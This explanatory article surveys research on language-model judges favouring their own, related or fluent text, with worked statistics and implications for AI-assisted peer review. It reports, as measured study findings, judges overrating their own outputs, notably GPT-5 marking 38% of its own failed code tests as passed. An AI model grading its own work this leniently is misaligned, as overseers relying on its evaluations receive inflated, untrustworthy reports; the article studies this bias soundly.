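# Why language models prefer their own writing and fluent text, and what follows when they review scientific papers

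## What preferences have been observed, and what is meant by each?

A large language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to each word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude use these probabilities to write their answers one word at a time. The same models can also grade text. In the past few years, developers have given them much of the grading that people used to do, including ranking chatbots, choosing training examples for new models and, more recently, commenting on scientific manuscripts. Researchers call a model in this role a judge.

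Language-model judges are cheap and fast, and they agree with people fairly well. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, agreed with human verdicts more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. Some of the disagreement is systematic. Judges often give higher marks than human readers do to their own output, to the output of related models and to smooth machine-written prose in general. Here, saying that a judge "favours" a text means only that its scores or choices tilt towards that text.

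### How a judge gives a verdict

The judge receives a prompt containing instructions and the text to grade. In a pairwise comparison, the prompt includes a question and two answers, and the judge picks the better answer or declares a tie. Many judges tend to favor the answer in a particular position, so careful researchers run each comparison twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time.

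In single-answer scoring, the judge reads one text and returns a number. Scoring a hundred texts this way takes 100 judgments, whereas comparing every pair would take 4,950. But Zheng and colleagues warn that single scores can miss small differences between texts and may shift if the judge is replaced.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) study a newer form of evaluation, the rubric, in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The judge answers yes or no to each item on a list of criteria, and the score depends on how many the text meets. Some criteria are objective, such as whether an answer followed an instruction to use no commas, which a program can check. Others leave plenty of room for taste, such as whether medical advice has the right tone. In peer review, a journal's checklist is a rubric, while a conference reviewer who gives a paper 6 out of 10 is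 doing single-answer scoring.

Models now do some of this reviewing. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the organisers of AAAI-26, a major artificial intelligence conference, attached one clearly labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 main-track papers that reached full review. The system examined each paper's story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance in turn, then criticised and revised its own draft. Reviewing all the papers took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) calls this the largest deployment to date.

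The model-written reviews at AAAI-26 gave no scores or recommendations and did not replace any human reviewer. Senior committee members could read them when deciding which papers went forward, so any bias in this model reviewer (a judge that evaluates scientific manuscripts or proposals) could affect those decisions only through what it praised and overlooked.

### Four preferences that are easy to confuse

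Imagine a field study of floating panels on a reservoir, and two abstracts that report it. One is plain:

> We covered half of a reservoir with floating panels for two summers and measured evaporation. Losses fell by 31% in the first summer and 12% in the second. We do not know why the effect shrank.

The other is polished:

> Floating panels are a promising way to conserve water in reservoirs. In a two-summer field study, covering half the surface reduced evaporation by 31% in the first year and 12% in the second. The cause of the decline is not yet known.

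Suppose experts find two abstracts equally good without knowing who wrote them. Three invented models then judge the abstracts. Alder 1 and Alder 2 come from one developer, and Birch comes from another. If a model favors one abstract, the type of preference it shows depends on who wrote each.

**Self-preference** means that a judge favours text that the same model wrote, beyond what its quality warrants. Suppose Alder 1 wrote the plain abstract and Birch wrote the polished one. Alder 1 keeps choosing the plain abstract, while Alder 2 and Birch split their votes evenly, as the experts do. Models wrote both abstracts and Alder 1 chose the less polished one, so a preference for machine-written or polished text can't explain its choice.

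A model that ranks its own answer first may be right, as Pombal and colleagues point out, so showing self-preference requires an outside standard of quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the rank outside judges give it. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, use human verdicts instead. In one example, a user asked for a list of blue items. GPT-4 explained that it could not see the objects around the user before giving its list, while the older GPT-3.5 just gave a list. People preferred the direct answer and GPT-4 preferred its own. Neither answer was wrong, and we cannot tell from one case whether GPT-4 favoured its own text or would have favoured that sort of preamble from anyone.

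**The same-family premium** is the extra score that a judge gives a text written by a model from its own family, compared with what other judges give the same text. A model family is a set of models from one developer and line, such as the Qwen or Claude models. Suppose the authors are the same as before, but Alder 1 now gives its own abstract no extra score, while Alder 2 scores that abstract higher and Birch does not. This pattern would be odd but possible, and it would show a family effect without self-preference.

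Studies isolate the premium by never showing a judge its own text. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) did this with four families of openly available models, two sizes in each. It compared the marks that different judges gave to text from the same family, for example checking whether the Yi judge rated Yi text higher than the Llama, Qwen and Gemma judges did. Comparing one judge's marks across several authors would have mixed favouritism with real differences in the quality of their answers.

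**Preference for machine-written text** means that judges favour text by any language model over human text of equal quality. Now a person writes the polished abstract and Birch writes the plain one. All three models choose the plain abstract by the same margin. Birch favours its own text no more than the Alder models do, so the cause is something all three judges share.

Laurito and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment of this kind with product descriptions, paper abstracts and film summaries. Five models each chose between a description written by a person and one written by a model from the same five. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalysed the results. For products, every model chose the machine-written description more often than human judges did, by 26 to 59 percentage points. Because the five models were both authors and judges, Żatuchin could separately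 test whether each model had an extra preference for its own text.

**Fluency bias** is a judge's preference for smooth, conventional or polished wording, whoever wrote it and whatever it says. If one person wrote both reservoir abstracts and the judges chose the more polished one, machine authorship could not explain the choice. Fluency in this sense is separate from correctness. The instructions for a fluency judge in *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) state that "A factually wrong sentence can still be fluent if it reads smoothly." Those instructions are narrower than the bias, since they also forbid the judge to mark a text down for lacking polish. In a survey of known biases, *Play Favorites* (2025) lists preferences for familiar text and for style separately from self-bias.

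In practice, the four preferences occur together. If Alder 1 chooses its own polished abstract over a person's plain one, any of the four could be the reason, and we cannot tell which from that choice alone. Researchers therefore have to design studies that separate them. King and Worthington, who compared AI-written with human-written reviews of the same papers, used a judge from a different family than the model that wrote the AI reviews. They also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style to test for a preference for machine text, and checked each review's claims against the manuscript to catch reviews that were fluent but generic. The rewriting tests only for a preference that depends on style, so it would not detect a preference for the points a model chooses to make.

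### What a model's probabilities measure

Several accounts of these preferences depend on how predictable a text is to the judge, which can be measured from the model's probabilities. Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In an example from the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), a model given "so long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" as the next word and 0.33 to "the". The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it.

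That product becomes tiny very quickly, so researchers take logarithms, which add up instead of multiplying. The sum is the text's log-likelihood. It is never above zero, and the closer it lies to zero, the better the model predicts the text. Long texts have lower sums than short ones merely because they are long. Perplexity removes the effect of length by averaging over the *N* tokens and then undoing the logarithm:

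$$\text{perplexity}(W) = P(w_1 \ldots w_N)^{-1/N} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln P(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})\right)$$

The textbook's chapter on *N-Gram Language Models* calculates perplexity for a toy language with three words, red, green and blue, using the five-word text "red red red red blue". One model gives every word a probability of 1/3. The text's probability is (1/3)⁵, and its perplexity is exactly 3, the number of equally likely words at each step. Another model gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two words 0.1 each. The text's probability rises to 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 0.04096. Its log-likelihood is about −3.20, or −0.64 per word, and its perplexity falls to 1.89.

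Perplexity depends on both the text and the model, so the same manuscript can be familiar to one judge and strange to another. Low perplexity also differs from fluency, because a graceful sentence full of rare terms may be hard to predict, while dull repetition may be easy to predict. Two judges' perplexities are comparable only if the models divide text into the same vocabulary of tokens.

In Awuni and colleagues' study, judges assigned an average log-probability of −0.69 per token to answers from their own model family and −1.38 to answers from other families. These correspond to perplexities of about 2 and 4.

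A judge's verdict also has a probability, which is easily confused with the probability of the text. When Wataoka and colleagues asked models to choose between answers A and B, they computed a score from the probabilities the judge gave to "A" and "B" as its next token. A text's perplexity, by contrast, depends on the probabilities of the words in the text. Experiments are needed to show whether a text's perplexity affects the verdict.

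### How models are trained

A model gets its probabilities from pretraining. Developers give it enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, and have it predict each token from the ones before. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. According to Jurafsky and Martin, this training alone gives a model much of its knowledge of language and the world. Developers then usually train the model on examples of instructions and good responses, which teaches it to answer a question instead of continuing it.

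Preference training uses comparisons, usually between two answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. In an example from an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), the prompt asks whether garlic helps with colds. The chosen answer says that it can help but may make you smell, and the rejected one exaggerates its benefits. The judgments may come from paid annotators, from signs of preference on the web or from other language models. Whoever judges only has to pick the answer they like more, and doesn't need to know how to write a better one. Training then makes the model more likely to produce answers like the chosen ones.

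Developers often use the comparisons to train a separate reward model, which gives any single answer a score, *r*. In the common Bradley–Terry formulation, the probability that answer *i* beats answer *j* is 1/(1 + e^−(*rᵢ* − *rⱼ*)), so an answer that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. Developers fit the reward model until these probabilities match the recorded choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers that score well. Some methods skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons.

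### First reports and competing explanations

The first reports date from 2023. In June, Zheng and colleagues borrowed the term "self-enhancement bias" from social psychology to describe a model favouring its own answers. GPT-4 gave itself a 10% higher win rate than human judges did, and Anthropic's Claude-v1 gave itself a 25% higher one, but both also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself. Zheng and colleagues wrote that they had too little data to determine whether the bias existed. In November, *LLMs as Narcissistic Evaluators* (Liu, Moosavi and Lin, 2023) tested automatic metrics that score a summary by the log-likelihood a model assigns to it. These metrics tended to give higher scores to summaries by their own underlying model, especially when they had no human-written summary for comparison. Such a metric favours its own model almost by construction, because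 models mostly write text to which they assign high probability. The same need not be true of a chatbot asked for its opinion.

There are four competing explanations for these preferences. A judge may favour text it finds easy to predict, and its own text is the easiest. It may favour its own writing because it can recognise it. Models may share a preference for a certain kind of prose, learned from similar training data, so that any model's text does well with any judge. Preference training may also have taught judges to reward surface polish. However, much of the measured preference may come from real differences in quality or from uncertain judging. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) found that only 51% of the examples in earlier findings stayed statistically significant after comparing a judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on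 another model's.

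## How much of the preference remains when quality is held equal?

Suppose a model gets 90 out of 100 maths problems right and a weaker rival gets 60. If the stronger model judges the two sets of answers fairly, it should still have a high raw win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which it chooses its own answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested 11 judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and found that the better a model was at a task, the more often it chose its own answers. The correlations were about 0.8 on each of three sets of problems.

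### Agreement with human verdicts

Wataoka and colleagues, who used human verdicts as their standard of quality, drew their data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the better one. For each judge, they took the pairs that included one of its own answers and compared two rates of agreement with people:

$$\text{bias} = P(\text{judge picks its own} \mid \text{people prefer it}) - P(\text{judge picks the other} \mid \text{people prefer the other})$$

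GPT-4 agreed with people in 1,852 of the 1,960 pairs where they preferred its answer, a rate of 0.945, but in 118 of the 278 pairs where they preferred the other answer, a rate of 0.425. The difference of 0.520 was the largest among the eight models tested.

GPT-4 chose its own answer in 2,012 of the 2,238 pairs, only 52 more than people did, an excess of 2.3 percentage points. People preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 pairs, and GPT-4 disagreed with them in 108 of those. They preferred the other answer in 278 pairs, and GPT-4 disagreed in 160. The gap between the two groups looks enormous because the second group is so small that 160 disagreements make up more than half of it.

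Ordinary human error alone can produce such a gap. For example, a judge might never be wrong and have written the better answer in 90 pairs out of 100, while people pick the worse answer 10% of the time. People would then prefer the judge's answer in 82 pairs (81 where it is better and one where they are mistaken), and the judge would agree with them in 81 of those. They would prefer the other answer in 18 pairs, but they would be mistaken in nine, so the judge would agree with them only half the time. The difference between these agreement rates, 99% and 50%, would give a measured bias of 0.49 for an unbiased judge. The 10% error rate is realistic, because two people who each err independently at that rate would agree in 82% of pairs, about as often as Zheng and colleagues' human judges did.

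The same arithmetic gives a negative bias for a model that loses most of its contests. This may partly explain why three of the older open models in the test seemed to undervalue their own answers.

### Tasks with an answer key

Chen and colleagues avoided human opinion by using tasks with checkable answers: maths problems, multiple-choice questions about facts, and short programs that they could run. Each of the 11 judges compared its answers with those of the same seven opponents. For their main measures they kept only the problems where one of the two answers was right and the other wrong, and calculated two figures:

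$$\text{legitimate share} = \frac{\text{times it chose its own right answer}}{\text{times it chose its own answer}}$$

$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{times it chose its own wrong answer}}{\text{times its own answer was wrong}}$$

On maths, Qwen2.5-72B, the largest Qwen model in the study, had a legitimate share of about 97%, meaning it was right in about 97% of the cases where it chose its own answer. Its harmful rate, the share of cases where it was wrong but still chose its own answer, was 86%. Both figures can be high because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a judge is right on 90 of 100 problems and chooses its own answer on all 90, as well as on eight of the ten it gets wrong. Its legitimate share would be 92% (90 of 98) and its harmful rate 80% (eight of ten).

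Stronger models tended to have higher harmful rates, especially on maths and factual questions. Chen and colleagues interpret this as overconfidence that could affect AI oversight. A less worrying explanation is that the judge repeats its own mistake, since a model that answered a problem wrongly finds that problem hard. A model that works out 12 hours for a train journey that takes 10 will probably get 12 again when it judges, and choose whichever answer agrees. It would do the same if another model had written that answer. The harmful rate cannot distinguish this from favouritism, because it does not compare how the judge treats its own mistakes with how it treats other models' mistakes.

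### Undeserved passes

Pombal and colleagues supplied that comparison for judges that mark texts against a list of criteria. Let *F*(*J*, *G*) be the share of the criteria failed by model *G*'s texts that judge *J* nevertheless marks as passed. Their ratio for a judge is

$$R(J) = \frac{F(J,J)}{\text{average of } F(J,G) \text{ over models } G \text{ from other families}}$$

A lenient judge will have a high rate on top and a high rate below, so leniency alone gives a ratio of about 1.

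In LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, each criterion was a test that the program should pass. GPT-5's programs failed 337 tests, and GPT-5 marked 128 of these (38%) as passed. When programs from other model families failed tests, GPT-5 marked an average of 1.9% as passed, one-twentieth of the rate for its own programs.

The ratio is so large because the lower of the two rates is so small. A less accurate judge could not reach 20, however biased it was. Llama 4 Scout passed 79% of its own failures and 68% of other models', a ratio of 1.17. Even if it had passed all of its own, the ratio would have been below 1.5. The difference between the two rates, 36 percentage points for GPT-5 and 11 for Scout, is easier to compare across judges. Because GPT-5's programs failed so few tests, the 128 undeserved passes could raise its overall score by only about 2 points.

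Pombal and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval of 16.6 to 24.6 for the ratio, calculated by resampling individual tests as if they were independent. But the 5,685 tests belong to 177 problems, and one faulty program can fail many tests, so the real uncertainty is probably greater.

GPT-5 was also the best programmer in the group, so its bugs may be harder to spot. To check this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5 and one other strong model had failed. The ratio fell to 5.5 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the other model and to 12.3 with Qwen 3 235B, each based on fewer than 250 tests. So the difficulty of spotting bugs explains some of the effect but not all. Still, two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. A model that misread the problem when writing its program may misread it the same way when marking that program.

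Elsewhere the ratios were much closer to 1. On IFEval, where the criteria are simple instructions such as avoiding commas, they ranged from 0.98 to 1.47, and only two of the 12 judges had ratios clearly above 1. On HealthBench, which uses doctors' criteria for medical conversations, they ranged from 0.71 for Llama 4 Maverick to 1.54 for GPT-5. HealthBench has no answer key, so the standard was a majority vote of five judges. GPT-5 gave itself 4.6 more points out of 100 than that vote and its own general leniency would account for, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 more. When Pombal and colleagues pooled all the judges in one statistical model, the average effect of authorship was indistinguishable from zero, partly because some judges overrated themselves while others underrated themselves.

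Judges often treated the output of related models much like their own. On code, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a ratio of 1.71 for its own programs and 1.70 for those of Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 had a ratio of 12 for GPT-oss-120B, a related open model.

### Another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues built a closer control. They took questions where the judge's own answer was worse than a reference answer, and found other models whose answers were also worse than the same reference. The judge then compared each of the worse answers with the reference. For judge *J*, another model *K* and reference *R*, the excess on question *x* is

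$$\Delta(x) = s_J(x, o_J, o_R) - s_J(x, o_K, o_R)$$

where *o* is an answer and *s* is the probability that the judge votes for the first of the two answers in the brackets. If the judge is simply bad at the question, both terms should be high and the excess should be close to zero.

When Llama 3.1 8B judged translations from German, it voted for its own worse translation with an average probability of 42.4%, compared with 39.3% for another model's worse translation. The 3.1-point excess is a much weaker self-preference than the 42.4% alone suggests.

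The study's abstract and introduction describe its headline figure, 89.6%, differently. The abstract seems to apply it to the results that stay statistically significant, while the introduction gives it as the share of measured self-preference that uncertain judging explains. The detailed results support the introduction. Excluding news summaries, the control reduces the measured preference by an average of 89.6% across 50 combinations of judge and task. In those combinations, judges voted for their own worse answer with an average probability of 39%, and an average excess of 5 points remained after the control.

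The average reduction of 90% doesn't measure how much of a known bias has gone away. The starting figure counts every vote for the judge's own worse answer as self-preference, so a judge that chose at random would start at 50% and end at zero. The average also includes reductions of more than 100%, which occur when a judge prefers other models' worse answers to its own.

The excess varies a good deal by task. These are averages over the judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested:

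| Task | Judges | Votes for own worse answer | Average excess, in points | Largest excess of any judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness of answers | 3 | 35% | 11 | 12 |
| Multiple-choice facts | 11 | 49% | 7 | 23 |
| Everyday instructions | 8 | 38% | 7 | 23 |
| Translation | 3 | 32% | 5 | 8 |
| Short programs | 11 | 33% | 4 | 10 |
| Maths | 11 | 39% | 2 | 20 |
| Reading comprehension | 3 | 33% | −3 | 7 |
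| News summaries | 2 | 48% | −21 | −18 |

On maths, nine of the 11 judges had no significant excess. Qwen2.5-72B had the largest excess, 20 points, but that figure is based on only 20 problems. The same model had the 86% harmful rate in Chen and colleagues' study, so most of that 86% seems to have come from problems it could not judge well, regardless of where the answers came from.

The negative figures for news summaries are somewhat doubtful because the summaries being compared may have differed in quality. The judges were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and the substitute summaries for GPT-4 came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3. Two summaries can both be worse than a reference without being equally bad. If the newer models wrote better summaries, a fair judge would have voted for those summaries more often.

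For questions with an answer key, Roytburg and colleagues ran a stricter version of the test. They kept only substitutes that gave the same wrong final answer as the judge, so only the reasoning differed. This deals with the train-journey problem, because a judge whose own answer was 12 hours now sees 12 hours in both versions. Averaged over questions on maths, facts and programs, three large judges still preferred their own version: Llama 3.3 70B by 13 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 12 and Qwen2.5-72B by 8. The other eight had an excess of zero or less. This is about the best evidence available that some judges do favour their own text, but it also suggests that most of the judges tested do not, at least on questions with definite answers.

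The control also weakens the evidence for having judges reason step by step before choosing. Chen and colleagues had found that harmful rates fell when judges did this, but the results were mixed with the control in place. Qwen2.5-14B's excess on maths rose from −3 points without reasoning to 18 with it. Reasoning may help judges solve the problems, which lowers the harmful rate, without making them less partial on those they still get wrong.

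### Same author, different judge

All of these methods need some way of deciding which answer is better. Awuni and colleagues, who compared different judges' verdicts on the same text, depended on this much less. Their Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi judges compared the four families' answers to 194 prompts. In each comparison, the winner received 1 point of support, the loser 0, and each side of a tie half a point. Let *P*(*j*, *c*) be the average support that judge family *j* gave to author family *c*. It has three parts:

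$$P(j,c) = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

The first term is the average, which is the same for every judge because each comparison is worth exactly one point. The second, *b*, is the author family's strength as judged by the whole panel. The third, *γ*, is the extra support this particular judge gives this author. By definition, the four *b* values add up to zero, as do the four *γ* values for each judge and the four for each author.

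The obvious way to look for bias is to compare a judge's support for its own family *f* with its support for the other three. Since the *b* values add up to zero, the other three families have an average *b* of −*b*<sub>f</sub>/3, and their average *γ* is likewise −*γ*<sub>ff</sub>/3. Subtracting these gives

$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{c \neq f} P(f,c) = \frac{4}{3}\,(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$$

The strength of the family, *b*<sub>f</sub>, is still in the result. If the author stays the same and the judge changes, *b*<sub>f</sub> appears in every term and cancels:

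$$P(f,f) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq f} P(j,f) = \frac{4}{3}\,\gamma_{ff}$$

Controlling for answer quality made a large difference to the measured bias. Qwen judges gave Qwen answers an average support of 0.620 and other families' answers 0.460, an apparent bias of 16 points. Yi judges appeared neutral, giving Yi answers 0.497 and the others 0.501. But Qwen's answers were the strongest in the panel and Yi's were the weakest. Judges from the other families gave Qwen answers 0.544 and Yi answers 0.421. Compared with those scores, Qwen and Yi judges each favored their own family's answers by 7.6 points.

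The premium was statistically significant in all four families and averaged 6.7 points. It was 8.4 points for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Without the Qwen judges, the average drops to 3.7 points. Across 72 variations of the analysis, it ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points and was never negative.

Fixing the author controls for differences in quality that all judges see, but not for the possibility that, for example, Qwen judges are better than other judges at noticing what is good about Qwen's answers. Awuni and colleagues therefore added human verdicts to their analysis for 248 of the comparisons, and the family effect did not shrink. However, the two annotators agreed on only two thirds of the items they labelled, so they could have missed small differences in quality.

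### The order of the answers

In the same study, the order of the two answers affected the judges' choices much more than the author's model family did. When Awuni and colleagues swapped the order, the winner changed in 55.4% of cases. For Gemma judges, it changed in 78.8%.

A judge that is merely unsure cannot be this inconsistent. If it picks its favourite with probability *p* each time, independently of the order, then the chance of two different winners is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is at most 50%, when *p* is one half. A judge that ignores the content and picks whichever answer comes first with probability *q* will name different winners with probability

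$$q^2 + (1-q)^2$$

which is never below 50%. Gemma's 78.8% corresponds to a judge that picks the first answer 88% of the time.

To keep this position bias out of their results, Chen and colleagues recorded a tie when the verdicts from the two orders conflicted, and Awuni and colleagues gave each answer half a point. This keeps a preference for the first answer from being counted as self-preference, but it also discards any real preference in the pairs where the verdict flipped. When only pairs with a stable winner were counted, the average same-family premium was 21 points instead of 6.7. The higher figure isn't a corrected estimate, because steadier judges contribute more of those pairs, and the pairs may be unusual in other ways. It does suggest that a judge with a strong position bias can have a stronger family preference than its score shows.

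### Pairs of equal quality

*Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared only answers of about the same quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 20 other models' answers to 100 everyday prompts on a ten-point scale, and two answers counted as equal if their scores were within a quarter of a point. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs that included its own answer. Yang and colleagues measured how often each model chose its own answer in both presentation orders, and subtracted how often it chose a designated answer in pairs by other models.

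Eight models favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers and three had no significant preference. The bias ranged from −23 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to +31 points for LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model from the Chinese company Meituan.

It is unclear how much of this is self-preference and how much is a taste in style. The subtraction doesn't remove general preferences for features such as length, although Yang and colleagues say it does. Their formula counts every pair of other models' answers twice, once with each answer as the designated one. Any consistent choice is therefore a success in one count and a failure in the other, so the rate they subtract is always half the share of pairs with a stable verdict. A judge that prefers long answers will get a positive score if it writes long answers and a negative score if it writes short ones, even if authorship has no effect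 on its choices.

The equal-quality rule is also fairly loose. The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on the average answer, about twice the margin that Yang and colleagues allowed for a pair. In a check using deliberately close cases, human experts agreed with the rule 79.8% of the time on which pairs were equal. A score near zero also does not always mean that the judge is fair. Llama 3.2 3B gave the same verdict in both answer orders for fewer than 2% of pairs, so it had almost no chance to show a preference.

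An experiment from June 2026 tested whether models favor their own writing when revising rather than judging, and found no evidence that they do. Models from four mid-tier families wrote drafts that broke an instruction, then had to accept or reject a correction that a program had already confirmed. They rejected good corrections to their own drafts about as often as models seeing the same drafts for the first time. The difference was 5.1 points over 85 comparisons, well within sampling error. But with so few comparisons, the experiment could not rule out effects smaller than about 13 points, so it could easily have missed a preference of the size that Awuni and colleagues measured.

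### How large is the remaining effect?

When answers are plainly right or wrong, most judges show little or no self-preference once the control accounts for problems they find hard. The exceptions are a few large models, and GPT-5 when it marks its own code. On open-ended work such as following everyday instructions, translating or answering truthfully, the remaining self-preference averages roughly 5 to 11 points in head-to-head votes. The remaining preference for models from the same family is about 3 to 8 points. Both are small compared with position bias and with the raw figures that first drew attention to the subject, but they can still change a ranking. Awuni and colleagues found that neighbouring models in the top ten of AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that compares chatbots by win rate, typically differed by only 1.1 points.

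An average across all language models hides much of the variation between model families, and the same families tend to stand out in different studies. Roytburg, Awuni and Yang found that Gemma judges clearly preferred their own or related models' answers to everyday prompts. Llama judges showed the smallest such preference in Awuni and colleagues' panel, and underrated their own answers in medical conversations. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured other models' answers to everyday prompts, was about neutral on medical ones, and overrated its own code.

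None of these experiments involved scientific manuscripts. A manuscript has no answer key, so the open-ended tasks are probably the better guide. But their figures come mainly from side-by-side votes, and a model reviewer usually reads one paper at a time. In Pombal and colleagues' tests on IFEval, judges showed more self-preference when they compared two answers directly than when they scored each one alone. The preference may therefore be smaller when a model reviews a single manuscript than it was in the side-by-side votes. It may also depend on the wording of each text, since the family effect that Awuni and colleagues found shrank by more than half when they accounted for how predictable each answer was to the judge.

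## Do judges favour text they find easy to predict?

In the panel that Awuni and colleagues tested, judges gave extra support to answers from their own model family, which they also found easier to predict than other answers. According to the familiarity explanation, they gave the extra support because the answers were easier to predict. A model writes by choosing words it assigns high probability to, so its own text has low perplexity for it. If judges overrate any text with low perplexity, they will overrate their own text, even if they cannot tell who wrote it. Related models assign similar probabilities, so their text should benefit too, though less.

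The first step, that models find their own text easier to predict, is well supported. Wataoka and colleagues measured perplexity for six open models, and each assigned lower average perplexity to its own answers than to other models' answers. The second step, that low perplexity itself raises a text's score, is disputed. If low perplexity is the only reason a judge prefers its own text, the judge should treat its own text and another model's text alike when it finds them equally predictable.

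### Why would predictability affect a score?

The probability a model assigns to a text is separate from the probability it assigns to a verdict on that text, so the familiarity explanation needs a link between the two. Researchers have suggested several possible links.

Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, point out that a judge generates its score from learned likelihoods, so the likelihood it assigns to an essay could influence the score. They offer this as an intuition, without describing a mechanism. Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, draw an analogy with people, citing the psychologist Robert Zajonc's 1968 work on how people come to like things simply because they are familiar.

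Wataoka and colleagues suggest that training may explain this preference. Pretraining and later training on dialogues both lower a model's perplexity on the text it sees. Text that still has high perplexity is probably of a kind that was rare in training, and may concern subjects the judge does not fully understand. The judge would then give lower scores to text it can't follow. But GPT-4 showed the largest self-preference of the models they tested, even though it had the widest knowledge. In individual cases, they found that GPT-4's choices often depended on style, such as whether an answer stated its premises first. They suggest that GPT-4 may choose between answers of similar quality by how well each fits the policies it has learned.

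That last suggestion is a different explanation. If training taught GPT-4 both to begin answers with a disclaimer and to approve of disclaimers, its own answers would have low perplexity and high scores, but the low perplexity would not cause the high scores.

### The first measurements

The idea dates from 2024, when all three of these papers first appeared. Ohi and colleagues used two tasks for which human ratings exist: turning structured data into sentences, and correcting grammatical errors. They measured what they call likelihood bias with a rank correlation, ρ:

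$$\text{bias score} = \rho\big(\log P(\text{text} \mid \text{task}),\ \text{judge's score} - \text{human score}\big)$$

A bias score of 0 means the judge's disagreements with people are unrelated to how likely the text is, while a score of 1 means the more likely a text is, the more the judge overrates it. GPT-3.5 scored 0.38 and 0.43 on the two tasks, and the open model Llama 2 13B scored 0.17 and 0.21.

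The judges' bias scores were 0.43 and 0.28 when they rated how relevant a sentence was to the data, and 0.26 and 0.20 when they rated fluency. The fluency scores may be lower because people also reward predictable wording when they rate fluency, and the measure only counts disagreement with people. Predictable wording shouldn't affect a rating of relevance.

The formula does not adjust log-likelihood for length, so a judge that marked long sentences down more than people did would also get a positive bias score.

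Stureborg and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human experts on 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 news articles. They sorted the summaries by the rating each had received, then averaged the perplexity of the summaries, and of the articles, at each rating. These are the averages for coherence:

| Coherence rating | Summaries, rated by GPT-4 | Summaries, rated by experts | Articles, by GPT-4's rating of the summary | Articles, by experts' rating of the summary |
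|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 had a perplexity 2.8 lower than those it rated 2, while the difference for the experts' ratings was only 0.4. For fluency ratings, the differences were almost equal, at 1.4 for GPT-4 and 1.3 for the experts, which matches the pattern in Ohi and colleagues' results.

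The averages for the articles are harder to explain by a preference for familiar wording. GPT-4 gave higher marks to summaries of predictable articles, even though it was not grading the articles themselves. The experts showed no such tendency. Some of the association may therefore come from the subject matter. The averages also depend on how each rater uses the scale. For example, GPT-4 gave high marks for consistency less often than the experts did, and if a rater seldom gives a 5, the few summaries that get one will be a more extreme group.

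Both studies also had to use another model's probabilities, because OpenAI did not release those of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Stureborg and colleagues used text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and Ohi and colleagues used Llama 2 in place of GPT-3.5. Oddly, likelihood bias was about twice as strong for GPT-3.5, measured with Llama's probabilities, as for Llama, measured with its own. This doesn't prove that how predictable a text is to the judge itself is unimportant, because Llama was the weaker judge on the first task and noisy scores lower any correlation. But because the studies relied on other models' probabilities, the early evidence is mostly about text that is predictable to language models in general. A bias towards such text could explain a preference for machine-written prose, but we need the judge's own probabilities to explain why it prefers its own prose to another model's.

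### Own and other text at equal perplexity

Wataoka and colleagues had those probabilities for six of their eight judges. For each pair of answers from Chatbot Arena, they computed the judge's perplexity for both answers, given the user's question, and took the difference. They sorted the pairs into bins by this difference and calculated how often the judge chose the first answer in each bin. They used human votes on the same pairs as a baseline.

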